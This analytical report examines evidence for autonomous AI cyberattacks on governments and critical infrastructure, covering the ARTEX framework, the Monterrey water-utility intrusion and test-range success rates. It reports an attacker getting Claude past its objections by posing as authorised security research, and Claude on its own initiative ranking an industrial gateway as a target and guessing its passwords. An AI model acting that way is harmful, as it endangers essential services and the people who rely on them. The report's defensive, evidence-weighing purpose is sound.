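Several security researchers were unconvinced. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, Kevin Beaumont objected that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the digital traces that other organisations could look for in their own records. Daniel Card called the announcement a marketing stunt. Dan Tentler, founder of security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get results from the models that nobody else could. Murray (2025) reports in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that many people in the industry thought the AI's role was unclear.

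*Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* records that some also argued that agents could not yet complete tasks with many steps without human input, and that they automated attacks little better than decades-old hacking tools. This view was reasonable in 2025 but no longer holds for the newest models, which have completed long attacks on simulated networks without help.

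The complaint about evidence is still valid, because readers cannot verify the 80–90% figure from Anthropic's published account. Some outsiders may have been able to check the company's claims, since Anthropic says it notified the affected organisations and worked with authorities. Anthropic was also reporting on its own product. Admitting that criminals or spies misused Claude is embarrassing, but it also advertises how capable the model is, and Anthropic used the same announcement to recommend AI for defence.

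The hackers relied on common open-source tools, so Beaumont also expected existing detection systems to recognise most of what they did. If he is right, a closely monitored organisation would have had a good chance of noticing the campaign, even though an AI model was running the tools.

### ARTEX and similar tools

GTG-1002 built its own system around Claude, but attackers can also download ready-made systems. These programs, which security agencies call agentic offensive frameworks, connect a language model to ordinary hacking tools so that the model can plan an attack, read the results and adjust. The best known is ARTEX, which came out in July 2026 and was involved in the WorkOS accident.

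According to *ARTEX explained* (Shivam, 2026), an operator gives ARTEX a target and an objective, and the program divides the objective into tasks for specialised agents. The operator can watch the agents and intervene through a dashboard. ARTEX can therefore run an attack alone or under close supervision, and evidence that an attacker used it does not show which happened.

ARTEX's developer, known online as Autumn-27, said it was meant for authorised security tests and removed it from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse. Copies and a commercial version still circulate. ARTEX has no model of its own. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026), the FBI said in a notice of 13 November that attackers mostly connected it to DeepSeek's Flash models, which are cheap and showed no visible safeguards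 when a request was framed as security testing.

The notice and accounts of it describe several campaigns. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* (2026) gives the most figures.

| Campaign | Organisations targeted | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Customers of ConnectWise, an IT management company | More than 2,250 | At least 162 compromised |
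| Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group | More than 200 | At least 9 compromised |
| A South Korean criminal gang | More than 90 | About 8.2 million records stolen |
| Three South Korean banks | 3 | Data on about 67,000 people exposed |

These are among the few figures on real attacks that include both targets and successes. They give a minimum success rate of about 7% for the ConnectWise customers and under 5% for Vapor Panda. Both rates are uncertain. The ConnectWise customers shared a supplier that the attackers had already compromised, so the 2,250 attempts were not independent. For Vapor Panda, The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports about 140 breached targets, which would put the rate nearer 70%. The two counts may measure different things.

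An attacker that succeeds at the lower rates is far from reliable, but those rates may be enough for a group like Vapor Panda, which could apparently try 200 organisations and keep whatever it got.

Many of the victims were easy to break into. The South Korean institutions lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication (a second login check beyond the password), according to International Business Times Australia's *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* (2026). The FBI says ARTEX is especially good at finding systems that get less attention than a company's main applications, such as supplier portals and old services. Britain's NCSC similarly found that these frameworks mostly exploit default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems.

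The fastest ARTEX intrusions went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours. That is quicker than any Zero Energy run, but the victims were probably much less well protected than Zero Energy, and the attackers mostly used weaker models. The autumn campaigns therefore show what cheap models can do to poorly protected targets, and probably understate what a model like GPT-6.2 Astra could do.

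The banks are the named victims closest to critical infrastructure, since most governments include finance in that category. The banks' attackers combined ARTEX with Claude Code agents and took personal data, but there is no sign in the accounts that they controlled the systems that move money.

### The European Commission

The European Commission, the EU's executive, detected an intrusion on 22 October and disclosed it on 19 November. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called it "AI generated" and said the attackers had used a publicly available tool, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *European Commission Confirms AI-Driven Cyber-Attack Took Systems Offline* (2026). His only explanation of the phrase was that the attack "was done with AI tools", which does not necessarily mean that the AI acted on its own.

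Politico identified the tool as ARTEX. Evans (2026) reports in *European Commission Targeted By AI Cyberattack* that CERT-EU, which handles security incidents for EU institutions, had said on 5 November that ARTEX was "highly likely" to be behind similar activity against the bodies it protects. The Commission has not explained how the attackers got in or what they did by hand.

The European Commission took several applications offline as a precaution. Politico reported that these included systems for payslips and medical reimbursements, and put the disruption at ten days, according to WAM's *AI tools used in cyberattack on European Commission* (2026). The Commission later confirmed that attackers had stolen the names and email addresses of people registered with EU Academy, its online learning site, according to Playtech's *Comisia Europeană confirmă furtul de date personale în urma unui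 atac cibernetic* (2026). It did not say how many people were affected.

### The Department for Work and Pensions

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions noticed unusual activity on Thursday 26 November and took several online services down. Two days later it confirmed a deliberate attack, calling it "an attempt to gain unauthorized access to our systems" (The Korea Times, *UK's biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by cyberattack*, 2026). That wording does not make clear whether the attackers got in. The department found no evidence that they had compromised personal details.

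The prime minister told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that AI tools appeared to have enabled the attack. The government has not named the tools or methods, and International Business Times UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) warns against mistaking the government's assessment for a completed forensic finding.

Millions of people could not open their accounts or apply for benefits online because the department itself had switched the services off. It kept making its regular payments, about 2.5 million a day according to LBC's *DWP cyber incident ‘probably an attack’, former UK technology chief says*. There is no sign that an intruder reached the system that decides and issues those payments. The case shows that an attack can interrupt a public service without taking control of it, if the defenders think a shutdown is safer.

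### The Canadian government

Canada's case involves a confirmed breach of the foreign ministry's online system for issuing permits to export controlled goods, including firearms. The ministry discovered the breach on 25 November. The system was back in service on 28 November, according to Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026). The breach affected 4,600 people or organisations and 125,000 documents, according to BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada’s military export system, government says*. On 30 November the government said it had detected unauthorised activity in its networks over several weeks, apparently by attackers using AI-enabled tools.

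The attackers also targeted the defence department and a military recruitment website, according to Juno News' *Canadian government besieged by a barrage of cyberattacks*. The defence minister would not say whether a foreign state was responsible. The government has not described how the attackers entered, but it said that many of the techniques and vulnerabilities in such attacks are well known and that AI helps attackers find and use them faster. Its statement did not link the activity to the British or European attacks, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026).

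Britain and Canada both list government as an infrastructure sector, which includes the pensions department and the Canadian ministries. It is less clear whether the Commission counts, because the public administration sector on the EU's list covers member states' authorities. Not every system in a listed sector is critical. A country can manage for three days without issuing export permits, but it would struggle if it couldn't pay pensions for a month.

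### Official warnings about critical infrastructure

The American cybersecurity agency, CISA, has made the most direct official statement linking these tools to infrastructure. In late November it said it had "observed and responded to numerous incidents" involving agentic offensive frameworks at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations, as quoted in Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies* reports that CISA did not give the number of incidents or name the federal agencies. An incident could be anything from a blocked attempt on a website to the loss of a whole network. The statement shows that attackers have used these frameworks against infrastructure organisations, but not how far they got or how much of the work they left to the AI.

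Italy and Switzerland used stronger language in late November, warning of autonomous AI-driven attacks on organisations in their critical infrastructure sectors. On 5 December the FBI said that attackers were using AI tools for various stages of intrusions with limited human involvement, and that infrastructure was among the targets, according to Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets*. Press accounts of these warnings identify no case with a named utility and the attacker's records. If one of these authorities published such a case, it could be the closest match to the claim so far.

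The New York Times reported on 4 December that American officials suspected China-linked hackers of using ARTEX to break into systems connected to the CIA, the FBI and the Agriculture Department. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* reports that the CIA system was unclassified and that no agency has publicly confirmed the link to ARTEX or China.

### Official advice on defence

CISA says the frameworks change the speed and scale of attacks, but not the techniques attackers use or the weaknesses they target. Its advice is therefore mostly familiar. It tells organisations to put fewer systems on the internet, install patches, require stronger logins and divide their networks so that an intruder can't move freely. It also advises them to watch for sudden bursts of activity and decide in advance who may cut off an attacker.

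The NCSC also recommends measures aimed specifically at agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Error messages should not reveal anything an agent could use to plan its next move. Defenders can also leave false passwords and other tripwires where no legitimate user would go, to raise an alarm and use up the agent's time. Ireland's cybersecurity agency expects these tripwires to work because agentic tools currently favour speed over stealth.

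The FBI is giving similar advice to companies and local governments through all 55 of its field offices in Countershift, a 90-day campaign that began on 30 November. The campaign covers utilities as well as finance, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Launches Countershift to Combat AI-Driven Cyber-Attacks* (2026). One of its aims is to prepare organisations to "defend at machine speed". Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems says this is difficult because an alert may arrive within seconds, but deciding to take a working system offline can still take an hour. The decision could take longer at a power station, where a shutdown may itself cause an outage.

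This advice assumes that good basic security still stops most of these attacks. The known cases fit that assumption, since many began with weak or leaked passwords. The best evidence for it would be figures on how often the same tools failed against well-protected organisations, but the agencies have not published any.

### How investigators establish what the AI did

Records from the attackers' own tools are the strongest evidence. Researchers at the security company Check Point gained access to the databases of 10 badly configured ARTEX installations, and Amazon's decoy servers captured records from ARTEX agents during October and early November. Such records can contain the original objective, the agents' actions and any later instructions from the operator. But they come from attackers who made mistakes, and the 10 installations are unlikely to represent the rest of the 1,608 ARTEX dashboards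 that Check Point found open to the internet. A person may also have chosen the target, bought a stolen password or finished the attack by hand with another program, leaving no entry in the database.

A model's developer can review what its customers typed and what the model did, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. These records can show how often people stepped in, at least within the customer's account. They don't show what the attackers did with other tools, and the developer may not know whether a command worked on the victim's network. If attackers run an open-weight model on their own computers, no outside company has these records. In the Hugging Face intrusion, both the developer and the victim had records.

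Most victims have only the traces on their own network, where the usual clue that an AI agent did the work is timing. Thousands of requests in a few minutes, at any hour and with quick changes of method, suggest an agent. But speed alone can't distinguish an agent from a conventional scanning program, because such programs have produced fast bursts for decades and ARTEX itself runs existing tools. A two-hour pause is equally ambiguous, since a person might have been reviewing the findings or the attacker might have run out of credit with a model provider.

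The style of malicious code is even weaker evidence. Tidy explanatory comments or calls to functions that don't exist may suggest that a language model wrote the code, but they don't show who ran it, and many programmers now write code with AI help. An attacker can also remove the comments.

Several signs together can make a good case that an AI agent took part in an attack. It is much harder to show that the agent acted autonomously, because investigators need a nearly complete record from the attacker's side to rule out human decisions during the attack. The governments have published no such record for the attacks on the Commission, the pensions department or Canada. Their statements are best read as claims that attackers used AI under an unknown degree of human control.

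### The campaigns and the six conditions

The campaigns meet the condition that the target be a real operator. The victims had their own staff, customers and accumulated equipment, and some belonged to listed infrastructure sectors. In several campaigns the attackers also broke in from outside, though they sometimes started with leaked passwords, and the ConnectWise customers were exposed through their supplier.

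None of the attacks described here is known to have given an AI control of a system that runs an essential service. The attackers are known to have stolen data, such as the email addresses of EU Academy users and personal information held by South Korean banks. The three public bodies took services offline themselves, and Britain's benefit payments continued.

GTG-1002 does not meet the condition that no human makes a decision along the way, because its operators stepped in several times in each attempt. ARTEX could meet it when an operator sets an objective and then does not intervene. Some of the autumn intrusions may have happened this way, but the public accounts do not establish that any of those against infrastructure victims did.

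The Commission, the pensions department and Canada all detected the activity and responded, so somebody was monitoring at least part of their networks. The Canadian breach still affected 125,000 documents. It is unclear how quickly the defenders reacted or whether an AI system adapted to their response. The South Korean institutions were less well protected.

Attempts and successes are known only roughly, and only for a few campaigns. The ConnectWise and Vapor Panda figures count organisations rather than attempts, and their success counts are minimums that later investigations could raise. The figures also mix well-defended and poorly defended targets, so they don't show how often attacks on well-defended ones succeed.

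## Attacks on water, power and industrial sites, and the part AI played

In July 2026 attackers shut down the water treatment plant in the small town of Braham, Minnesota, and a cyberattack kept a British power plant offline for four days. Officials have not publicly attributed either attack to AI. AI did most of the technical work in an earlier attack on the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, but as far as investigators can tell, that attacker never got beyond the office network.

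### The intrusion into Monterrey's water utility

The attack on the utility was part of a campaign against Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026. According to Check Point, the cybersecurity company Gambit Security learned how the attackers worked by recovering files from servers the attackers controlled. Gambit published its first findings on 24 February and a technical report on 10 April, Live Science reports. Gambit counted nine government victims, while Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* counts 11, plus the utility.

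Much about the wider campaign is still uncertain. Check Point describes a single operator, while Live Science describes a small group. Gambit says the attackers took about 195 million taxpayer records, but Mexico's tax authority and national electoral institute have dismissed the reported breach, according to SC Media. The evidence on the utility is more detailed. At Gambit's request, Dragos examined more than 350 artefacts from that part of the material, mostly AI-written malicious scripts.

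The attacker had Anthropic's Claude plan the intrusion, write the tools and revise them when they failed, and had OpenAI's GPT models sort the stolen data and write it up in Spanish. Claude's main script had 17,000 lines and 49 modules, all based on publicly known techniques. A second tool, for controlling hacked machines remotely, went from a basic version to a fully working one in two days. Dragos estimates that Claude did in hours what would traditionally have taken days or weeks.

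The attacker broke into the utility's office network in January 2026. Claude may not have been responsible for the break-in. Gambit found that the attackers got into several of the campaign's victims manually, according to Cybersecurity Dive (2026), and Dragos's account of Claude's work at the utility begins after the attacker was already inside.

The attacker then asked Claude to explore the internal network and gather information. The request did not mention industrial systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*. Within hours of getting access, Claude came across a server running an industrial gateway, which passes data between a plant's equipment and its office computers and has a web page for monitoring and control. Claude worked out what the gateway was for, classed it as valuable because of its importance to national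 infrastructure, and recommended it as a priority target.

A single password protected the web page. Claude suggested guessing it, read the manufacturer's documentation, and compiled lists of default and utility-specific passwords. It ran two rounds of automated attempts, all of which failed. The attacker went back to stealing data. SOCRadar lists about 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 supplier bid records from the utility.

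### What Claude started and what it achieved

Claude did more on its own initiative at Monterrey than its results suggest.

| Step | Who proposed it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring the office network | The attacker | Succeeded |
| Identifying the gateway and ranking it as a target | Claude, unprompted | Correct |
| Guessing the gateway's password | Claude | Failed twice |
| Entering the industrial network | – | No sign that it happened |

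The initiative matters because it led an attacker who had shown no interest in industrial equipment to try to reach it. Dragos says that far more attackers specialise in office networks than in industrial ones, and expects AI to lead some of them to equipment they would otherwise overlook. Recognising the gateway may not have taken much skill, since models learn about industrial software from public documents, but this attacker apparently lacked that knowledge.

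A basic protection stopped the attempt on the gateway, probably because the right password was on neither list. Dragos does not report that anyone at the utility noticed or blocked the guesses, so the case is weak evidence about how an AI system would do against an active defender. It is also a poor guide to the newest models, which AISI has seen experiment with unfamiliar services until they found a way in. A model like that might not have stopped after two rounds of guessing.

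Even with the right password, the attacker might not have been able to disrupt the water supply. Dragos found no sign that the attacker could see any of the utility's industrial operations, so Claude would still have had to work out how the pumps and valves worked together and what the gateway's account was allowed to change.

A human attacker also stayed involved throughout, and set the tasks, gave feedback on the tools and overcame Claude's objections. SC Media reports that Claude flagged requests to delete logs and command histories, and that the attacker got past this by presenting the work as authorised security research. The intrusion as a whole was semi-autonomous, though it is unclear whether the attacker approved the password attempts in advance.

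### A later campaign that reached water utilities

Attackers in Latin America continued to use AI in this way after February. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a campaign that affected a transport organisation, Mexican government ministries, and municipal water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. Unit 42 investigated an intrusion from April 2026 and found related servers still running in June. It discusses the campaign alongside Gambit's findings, but it is unclear whether the same people were behind the activity Gambit found.

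The attackers repeatedly failed to copy the files that hold a Windows network's passwords, and tried a series of numbered scripts with small corrections. One of their servers ran NextChat, a program for typing questions to several AI models from one web page. Unit 42 concludes that the attackers relied on these models to write the scripts that got round each problem. This suggests that a person, rather than an autonomous agent, carried out the attack by passing problems to a chatbot and running its answers.

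Unit 42 does not report that the attackers reached industrial equipment at any of the water utilities. It could study the attackers' methods partly because they had left the NextChat server open to the internet, and it would have had much less evidence if they had been more careful.

### The August warning about Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026 five US agencies warned about attackers who were using AI to prepare attacks on industrial controllers, according to a press release from NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency. Their advisory AA26-231A, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026), covers controllers made by the German company Siemens and used in water, energy, chemicals, food production and other sectors.

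The agencies say the attackers used AI-generated scripts that imitated legitimate monitoring tools for "reconnaissance and capability development". The scripts can read and change a controller's memory, settings and program. According to the agencies, AI greatly reduces the expertise and time needed to write such tools. The agencies do not explain how they know that AI wrote the scripts, and do not describe an AI system choosing targets or running an attack by itself.

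The targets were poorly protected. The attackers used internet scanning services to find controllers that were exposed online and had outdated software or other weaknesses. Some still had default passwords or almost no login protection. Siemens said the advisory contained no new vulnerabilities and that the attackers were exploiting possible misconfigurations, TechCentral.ie reports. The activity therefore doesn't show whether the attackers could break into plants that keep their controllers off the internet and monitor who connects to them.

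The agencies have not confirmed any damage. They list disrupted processes, safety incidents and broken equipment as possible consequences, and name no victim or attacker. But the advisory lists "read/write operations" on the controllers' data among the techniques in use, which means the attackers had gone beyond looking for targets and changed data on at least some devices. The agencies suggest the attackers may have been exploring, testing their tools or preparing for a later attack. This resembles the development and testing stage of the ICS Cyber Kill Chain, which comes before an attack is delivered.

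The list of targeted models includes the controllers that run plants' safety systems, but the agencies do not say that anyone has disabled one.

Some press reports used stronger language than the agencies did. Paganini (2026), in *NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE, and EPA Warn of Active AI-Assisted Attacks*, describes an active hacking campaign. That description is fair if any unauthorised change to a controller counts as an attack, but a reader could easily conclude that AI-assisted hackers were already disrupting factories and waterworks. The agencies use "active" to describe the threat, and they assess that the attackers were probably preparing to cause disruption later.

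### Water systems in Minnesota and other states

Three weeks before the advisory, attackers had disrupted water systems in Minnesota, hitting the industrial technology of more than 30 community systems on 26 and 27 July. Most confirmed cases involved equipment for monitoring and controlling water systems remotely (Stengle and Tucker, 2026, *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town’s water plant*). The state's IT agency said its count included every system where investigators had confirmed malicious activity, even if the water supply had continued as normal.

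The most serious effects in Minnesota that Stengle and Tucker describe were in Braham, which has about 1,700 residents. McLaughlin (2026), in *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*, reports that an operator arrived on Monday morning to find the treatment plant's pump wasn't working. The city said the attackers had shut down the operating controls, which stopped both the well and the plant. For a time, the city had only the water already in its tower. It asked residents to use as little as possible for a few hours, but found no problem with water quality.

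Other cities kept their services running. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Plymouth, with about 80,000 residents, lost communications with two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations, but crews ran the system by hand. South St. Paul and Maple Plain also kept service going after the attack affected their automated controls. Maple Plain declared a local emergency to support its response.

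The attackers relied on equipment that was open to the internet. Braham's mayor, Nate George, told The Bond Buyer that they came in through two internet ports that many of the state's water systems used, and that "anyone who was on those ports got hit". This would explain how they affected so many places in two days, since a method that worked on one system would probably work on the next. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI at George Mason University considers small utilities especially vulnerable because they have few security staff and little money.

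By 2 August at least seven states had reported attacks on water systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026). ITPro's *Iranian cyber attack on UK power plant ‘should concern every organization’* later put the number at more than a dozen. It describes attackers changing the network addresses of internet-exposed PLCs and setting passwords on them. Several utilities could no longer monitor their equipment, and some of it shut down. insider.gr's *Κυβερνοεπίθεση στη Βρετανία* also mentions flooding, lost water pressure and advice to boil water, but these claims are second-hand and need confirmation.

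American intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was probably behind the Minnesota attacks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026). The federal government had not officially confirmed this by 4 August, according to the University of Minnesota Water Resources Center's *Cyberattacks in Minnesota expose vulnerability of U.S. water systems* (2026). State investigators saw similarities in the timing and technology involved, but had not established that one attacker was responsible for every case.

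### The British power plant

In the same month, a cyberattack stopped a small gas generator in Britain for four days. The Telegraph first reported the attack on 22 August, and press reports attributed it to hackers linked to Iran. Britain's energy department confirmed an incident at a small generator and said there was never any risk to the wider energy system, according to The Irish Times (2026). The attack is believed to be the first to shut down a British power plant.

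SecurityBuzz's *UK Power Plant Cyberattack Comes Amid Wider OT Security Warnings* reports that it is not known how the attackers got in, which systems they reached or why the plant stopped. Why it stopped matters most for judging the attack. The stoppage would show that the attackers had controlled the process only if they had sent a command that stopped the generator. Staff may instead have shut it down themselves while they checked their systems, as Britain's pensions department did with its online services in November.

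*Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) describes the Iranian link as suspected. The role of AI is just as unclear, and none of these accounts attributes any part of the attack to an AI system.

### What attackers can do without advanced AI

The July attackers may have used AI to write scripts or look for targets, as many attackers now do, but exploiting the weaknesses reported in the American cases did not require it. Hackers were attacking small water facilities long before language models could write useful attack code. In 2016 the US Justice Department charged a group of Iranians over a cyberattack on a small dam near New York City, according to Stengle and Tucker.

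If an AI agent shut down a plant like Braham's by itself, investigators would need to know what protections the agent had overcome before treating the attack as evidence about defended sites.

AI could still make attacks on poorly protected sites more common, by helping people who don't know how to use a PLC and by searching continuously for exposed equipment. The Monterrey attacker, who seems to have known little about industrial systems, is an early example of someone getting that kind of help. The damage at any one site might be no worse than in Braham, but sending crews to 3,000 water systems would be much harder for a country than sending them to 30.

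The July attacks also show how much the outcome depends on what happens after the break-in. Braham had water in its tower, and Plymouth's crews could run their system by hand. Both limited the effect on residents, though neither would keep an intruder out. An AI agent trying to cause a long outage would have to overcome them as well.

### Dragos's assessment and what has happened since

Dragos wrote in early May 2026, when it published its findings on Monterrey, that autonomous AI systems compromising and disrupting infrastructure were "not currently observed in adversary activity" against industrial sites. It added that current models did not provide new capabilities specific to industrial systems, but did make those systems easier for attackers to notice.

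Dragos is in a good position to judge, because it sells software for monitoring industrial networks and investigates intrusions into them. It also has a commercial reason to emphasise threats, so its statement that it had not seen the most alarming one is more credible than a warning would have been. (The same article does recommend more monitoring, which Dragos sells.)

But Dragos sees only its customers' networks, the cases it is asked to investigate and whatever other researchers share. A small utility with an exposed controller and no security budget is unlikely to be a customer. Dragos learned of the Monterrey intrusion because Gambit had found the attacker's files and asked for help.

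WaterISAC, which shares threat information with American water utilities, reaches a similar conclusion in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk*, calling AI-enabled attacks "not yet autonomous or highly sophisticated". It was commenting on Dragos's findings, so its assessment is not independent evidence.

Since May, the August advisory has shown attackers using AI-written tools on controllers at American sites. In late November CISA also reported incidents involving AI attack tools at infrastructure organisations. The Italian and Swiss warnings of autonomous attacks come closest to contradicting Dragos, but press accounts of them do not identify any utility whose equipment an AI system took over.

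The models have also improved, and Booz Allen's laboratory test in October showed that AI models could operate real industrial equipment with people approving some of their actions. Dragos's account of what attackers had done still matches the public record, but its assessment of what models could add was based on those available in early 2026 and can no longer be relied on.

### How much missing reports prove

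No one has publicly documented an autonomous AI attack on a defended utility. The public would learn of one only if the operator noticed it, investigators established what the AI did, and someone published the findings.

Operators are most likely to notice an attack that stops equipment. In Braham, the operator found the pump off, and the city then traced the outage to a cyberattack. An intruder who only reads data from a controller leaves the pumps running, and many industrial networks have little monitoring that would detect the intrusion. The lack of reported attacks by AI agents is therefore stronger evidence that they have not caused outages than that they have not gained access.

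It is harder to find out what part AI played in an attack than to discover the attack. In the Mexico case, Gambit learned of the AI's role only by recovering files from the attackers' servers, and Unit 42 benefited from a server that the attackers had left open. Careless attackers are therefore overrepresented in the documented cases.

Even when the facts of an attack are known, they may stay private. According to Business Today's *Landmark hit*, a British government source told The Telegraph that generators above a certain size must report cyber incidents, but that the plant in the July incident was "nowhere near" the threshold. The rule therefore leaves out small sites, which are often the least protected. Even when a large generator does report an incident, the government doesn't have to tell the public.

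The NCSC dealt with more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and the organisations that support it in the year before June 2026, and linked three quarters of the attacks to hostile states, according to TrendAI. These figures don't show how many of the attackers reached industrial equipment or how many used AI.

The lack of public reports is better evidence against many autonomous AI attacks on infrastructure than against one. Suppose operators notice half of such attacks, investigators establish the AI's role in a fifth of those, and half of those findings become public within a year. These figures are invented, but not obviously unreasonable. Each attack would then have a 5% chance of becoming public (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5). If there had been one attack, the chance of hearing nothing would be 95%, so the lack of reports would be almost no evidence against it. If there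 had been 50, each with the same independent chance of becoming public, the chance of hearing about none would be only about 8% (0.95^50).

The absence of reports is therefore much stronger evidence against a wave of autonomous attacks than against a single one. It is weaker evidence about what AI systems can do, because a state might have a reliable system and be saving it for a war. The chances of missing each attack also may not be independent. If investigators everywhere lack the same records from the attacker's side, they could miss 50 attacks for the same reason they missed one.

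Delays in disclosure make the lack of public reports weaker evidence about the newest models. The British attack took place in July but became public only on 22 August, which SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* takes as a sign that the authorities wanted to keep it quiet. The industrial side of the Monterrey intrusion took more than three months to become public. GPT-6.2 Astra was released in November 2026. If someone used it against a utility that month and the findings took as long to appear as those from Monterrey, the public would not hear about it until February 2027 at the earliest.

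AI's role in an attack can also be overstated. A government or company may blame AI before it knows who did what, partly because that is less embarrassing than admitting it left a controller on the internet with its default password. A report of an autonomous attack would therefore need as much scrutiny as a lack of such reports.

### The attacks on utilities and the six conditions

These attacks meet the condition that the target have a real operator better than any other evidence does, because the victims included working water systems and a power plant. In Minnesota, the attackers also seem to have come in from outside. At Monterrey, nobody has shown that Claude made the first break-in.

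Braham meets the condition of control over the system that runs the service, because the attackers shut down the controls of the well and treatment plant. The Siemens attackers changed data on some controllers, but the agencies confirm no effect on a process. At Monterrey, Claude did not get past the gateway's login page. No AI system is known to have taken control of a utility's equipment without human direction.

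The attacker in Monterrey directed Claude's work, so the attack does not meet the condition that no human makes a decision along the way. The Siemens advisory describes the use of AI to write tools. No public account of the July attacks explains how the attackers divided the work, or whether they used AI at all.

There is little evidence that anyone was actively defending these sites. The Siemens attackers looked for poorly protected controllers, and Braham's operator discovered the attack only after the pump had stopped. The British plant's defences are unknown. Monterrey's gateway had a password that withstood two rounds of guessing, but that is a passive protection.

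Counts of attempts and successes are also missing. The attackers affected more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, but investigators have not published how many others the attackers tried. The number of controllers that the Siemens attackers failed to enter is unknown.

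## What success rates in tests say about a defended site

GPT-6.2 Astra took over Zero Energy, AISI's hardened simulated network, in 12 of 12 runs. The operator of a well-defended waterworks can't treat that score as the model's chance of taking over the plant. Twelve runs leave some doubt about the success rate even on Zero Energy, and a waterworks with a security team differs from that network in ways that could change the rate a great deal.

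### How much ten or twelve runs can show

A model that finishes 3 of 10 runs may have a true success rate above or below 30%, just as a fair coin can land heads three times in ten. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true success rates that fit a result reasonably well. With the exact method, the lower end is the rate at which a result at least this good would happen only one time in 40, and the upper end is the rate at which a result at least this bad would happen only one time in 40. For 12 successes in 12 runs, the lower end is the rate *p* for which *p*^12 = 0.025, or about 74%, and the upper end is 100%.

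| Model and network | Successful runs | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3, The Last Ones | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint, The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The two Mythos Preview checkpoints' scores on The Last Ones are weak evidence that the newer version is better, because each had only ten runs. If both versions were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 runs, chance alone would produce a gap of at least three successes about 37% of the time. The newer version probably is better, since it also completed Cooling Tower.

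These intervals assume that every run has the same chance of success and that no run affects another. The second assumption failed in AISI's July accident, where some agents reused an earlier agent's accounts.

More runs would narrow the intervals at little cost. If GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all of 72 runs, the lower end of its interval would rise to 95%. At the median cost of $168 a run, 72 runs would cost about $12,000.

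### Many runs on one network, or one run on many

Extra runs on Zero Energy would still be evidence only about Zero Energy. AISI did not pick it at random from all the hardened company networks in Britain. Even if it had, one success against one network would be consistent with anywhere from 2.5% to 100% of those networks being beatable.

Tests with many targets give more precise success rates. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 FrontierCyber challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the challenges are treated as a sample of similar ones, the interval for Astra's success rate is about 32% to 45%, much narrower than any in the table. But the targets are individual products, and Irregular chose them by predicted difficulty, so this rate is not the share of real sites the model could break into. Irregular also found that the model was not able to attack fully hardened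 targets successfully.

An average can also hide large differences between targets. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate on Irregular's ten multi-stage scenarios was 59%, but the model succeeded at least once on nine of them. The second figure matters more if an attacker can keep trying, while an attacker with one chance at one target would need the success rate for that target, which could be far above or below 59%.

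In *AGENTCYBERRANGE*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six AI systems on eight simulated company networks with 156 internal machines, and on a separate set of web applications. The best system, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, solved 31.7% of the tasks on the internal networks, and 46.3% when the researchers gave it more concrete hints about the weaknesses. Results also varied between repeated runs, and the researchers concluded that these systems were "not yet reliable end-to-end attackers". That conclusion predates the Astra models, but the effect of the hints is a reason to be cautious about any single score, because the model and the networks were the same both times.

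### When a defender can end the attack

The Last Ones has 32 steps, and the agent faced no penalty for setting off alarms. If a security team watching a similar network had a 5% chance of catching and stopping the attacker at each step, an attacker that never failed a step would finish about 19% of the time (0.95^32). It would finish about 72% of the time if the team's chance were 1% per step, and about 3% if it were 10%. A model that finishes 6 in 10 runs when nobody is watching would finish about 12% of the time against a team with a 5% chance per step (0.6 × 0.194).

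The 5% figure is invented, and nobody has published a measured one for a real security team against a frontier model. The example shows only that a small risk at each step can make a long attack likely to fail. It assumes that every step carries the same risk and that the outcome of one step doesn't affect the next. On The Last Ones, the later steps involve more work, which would give a defender more to notice.

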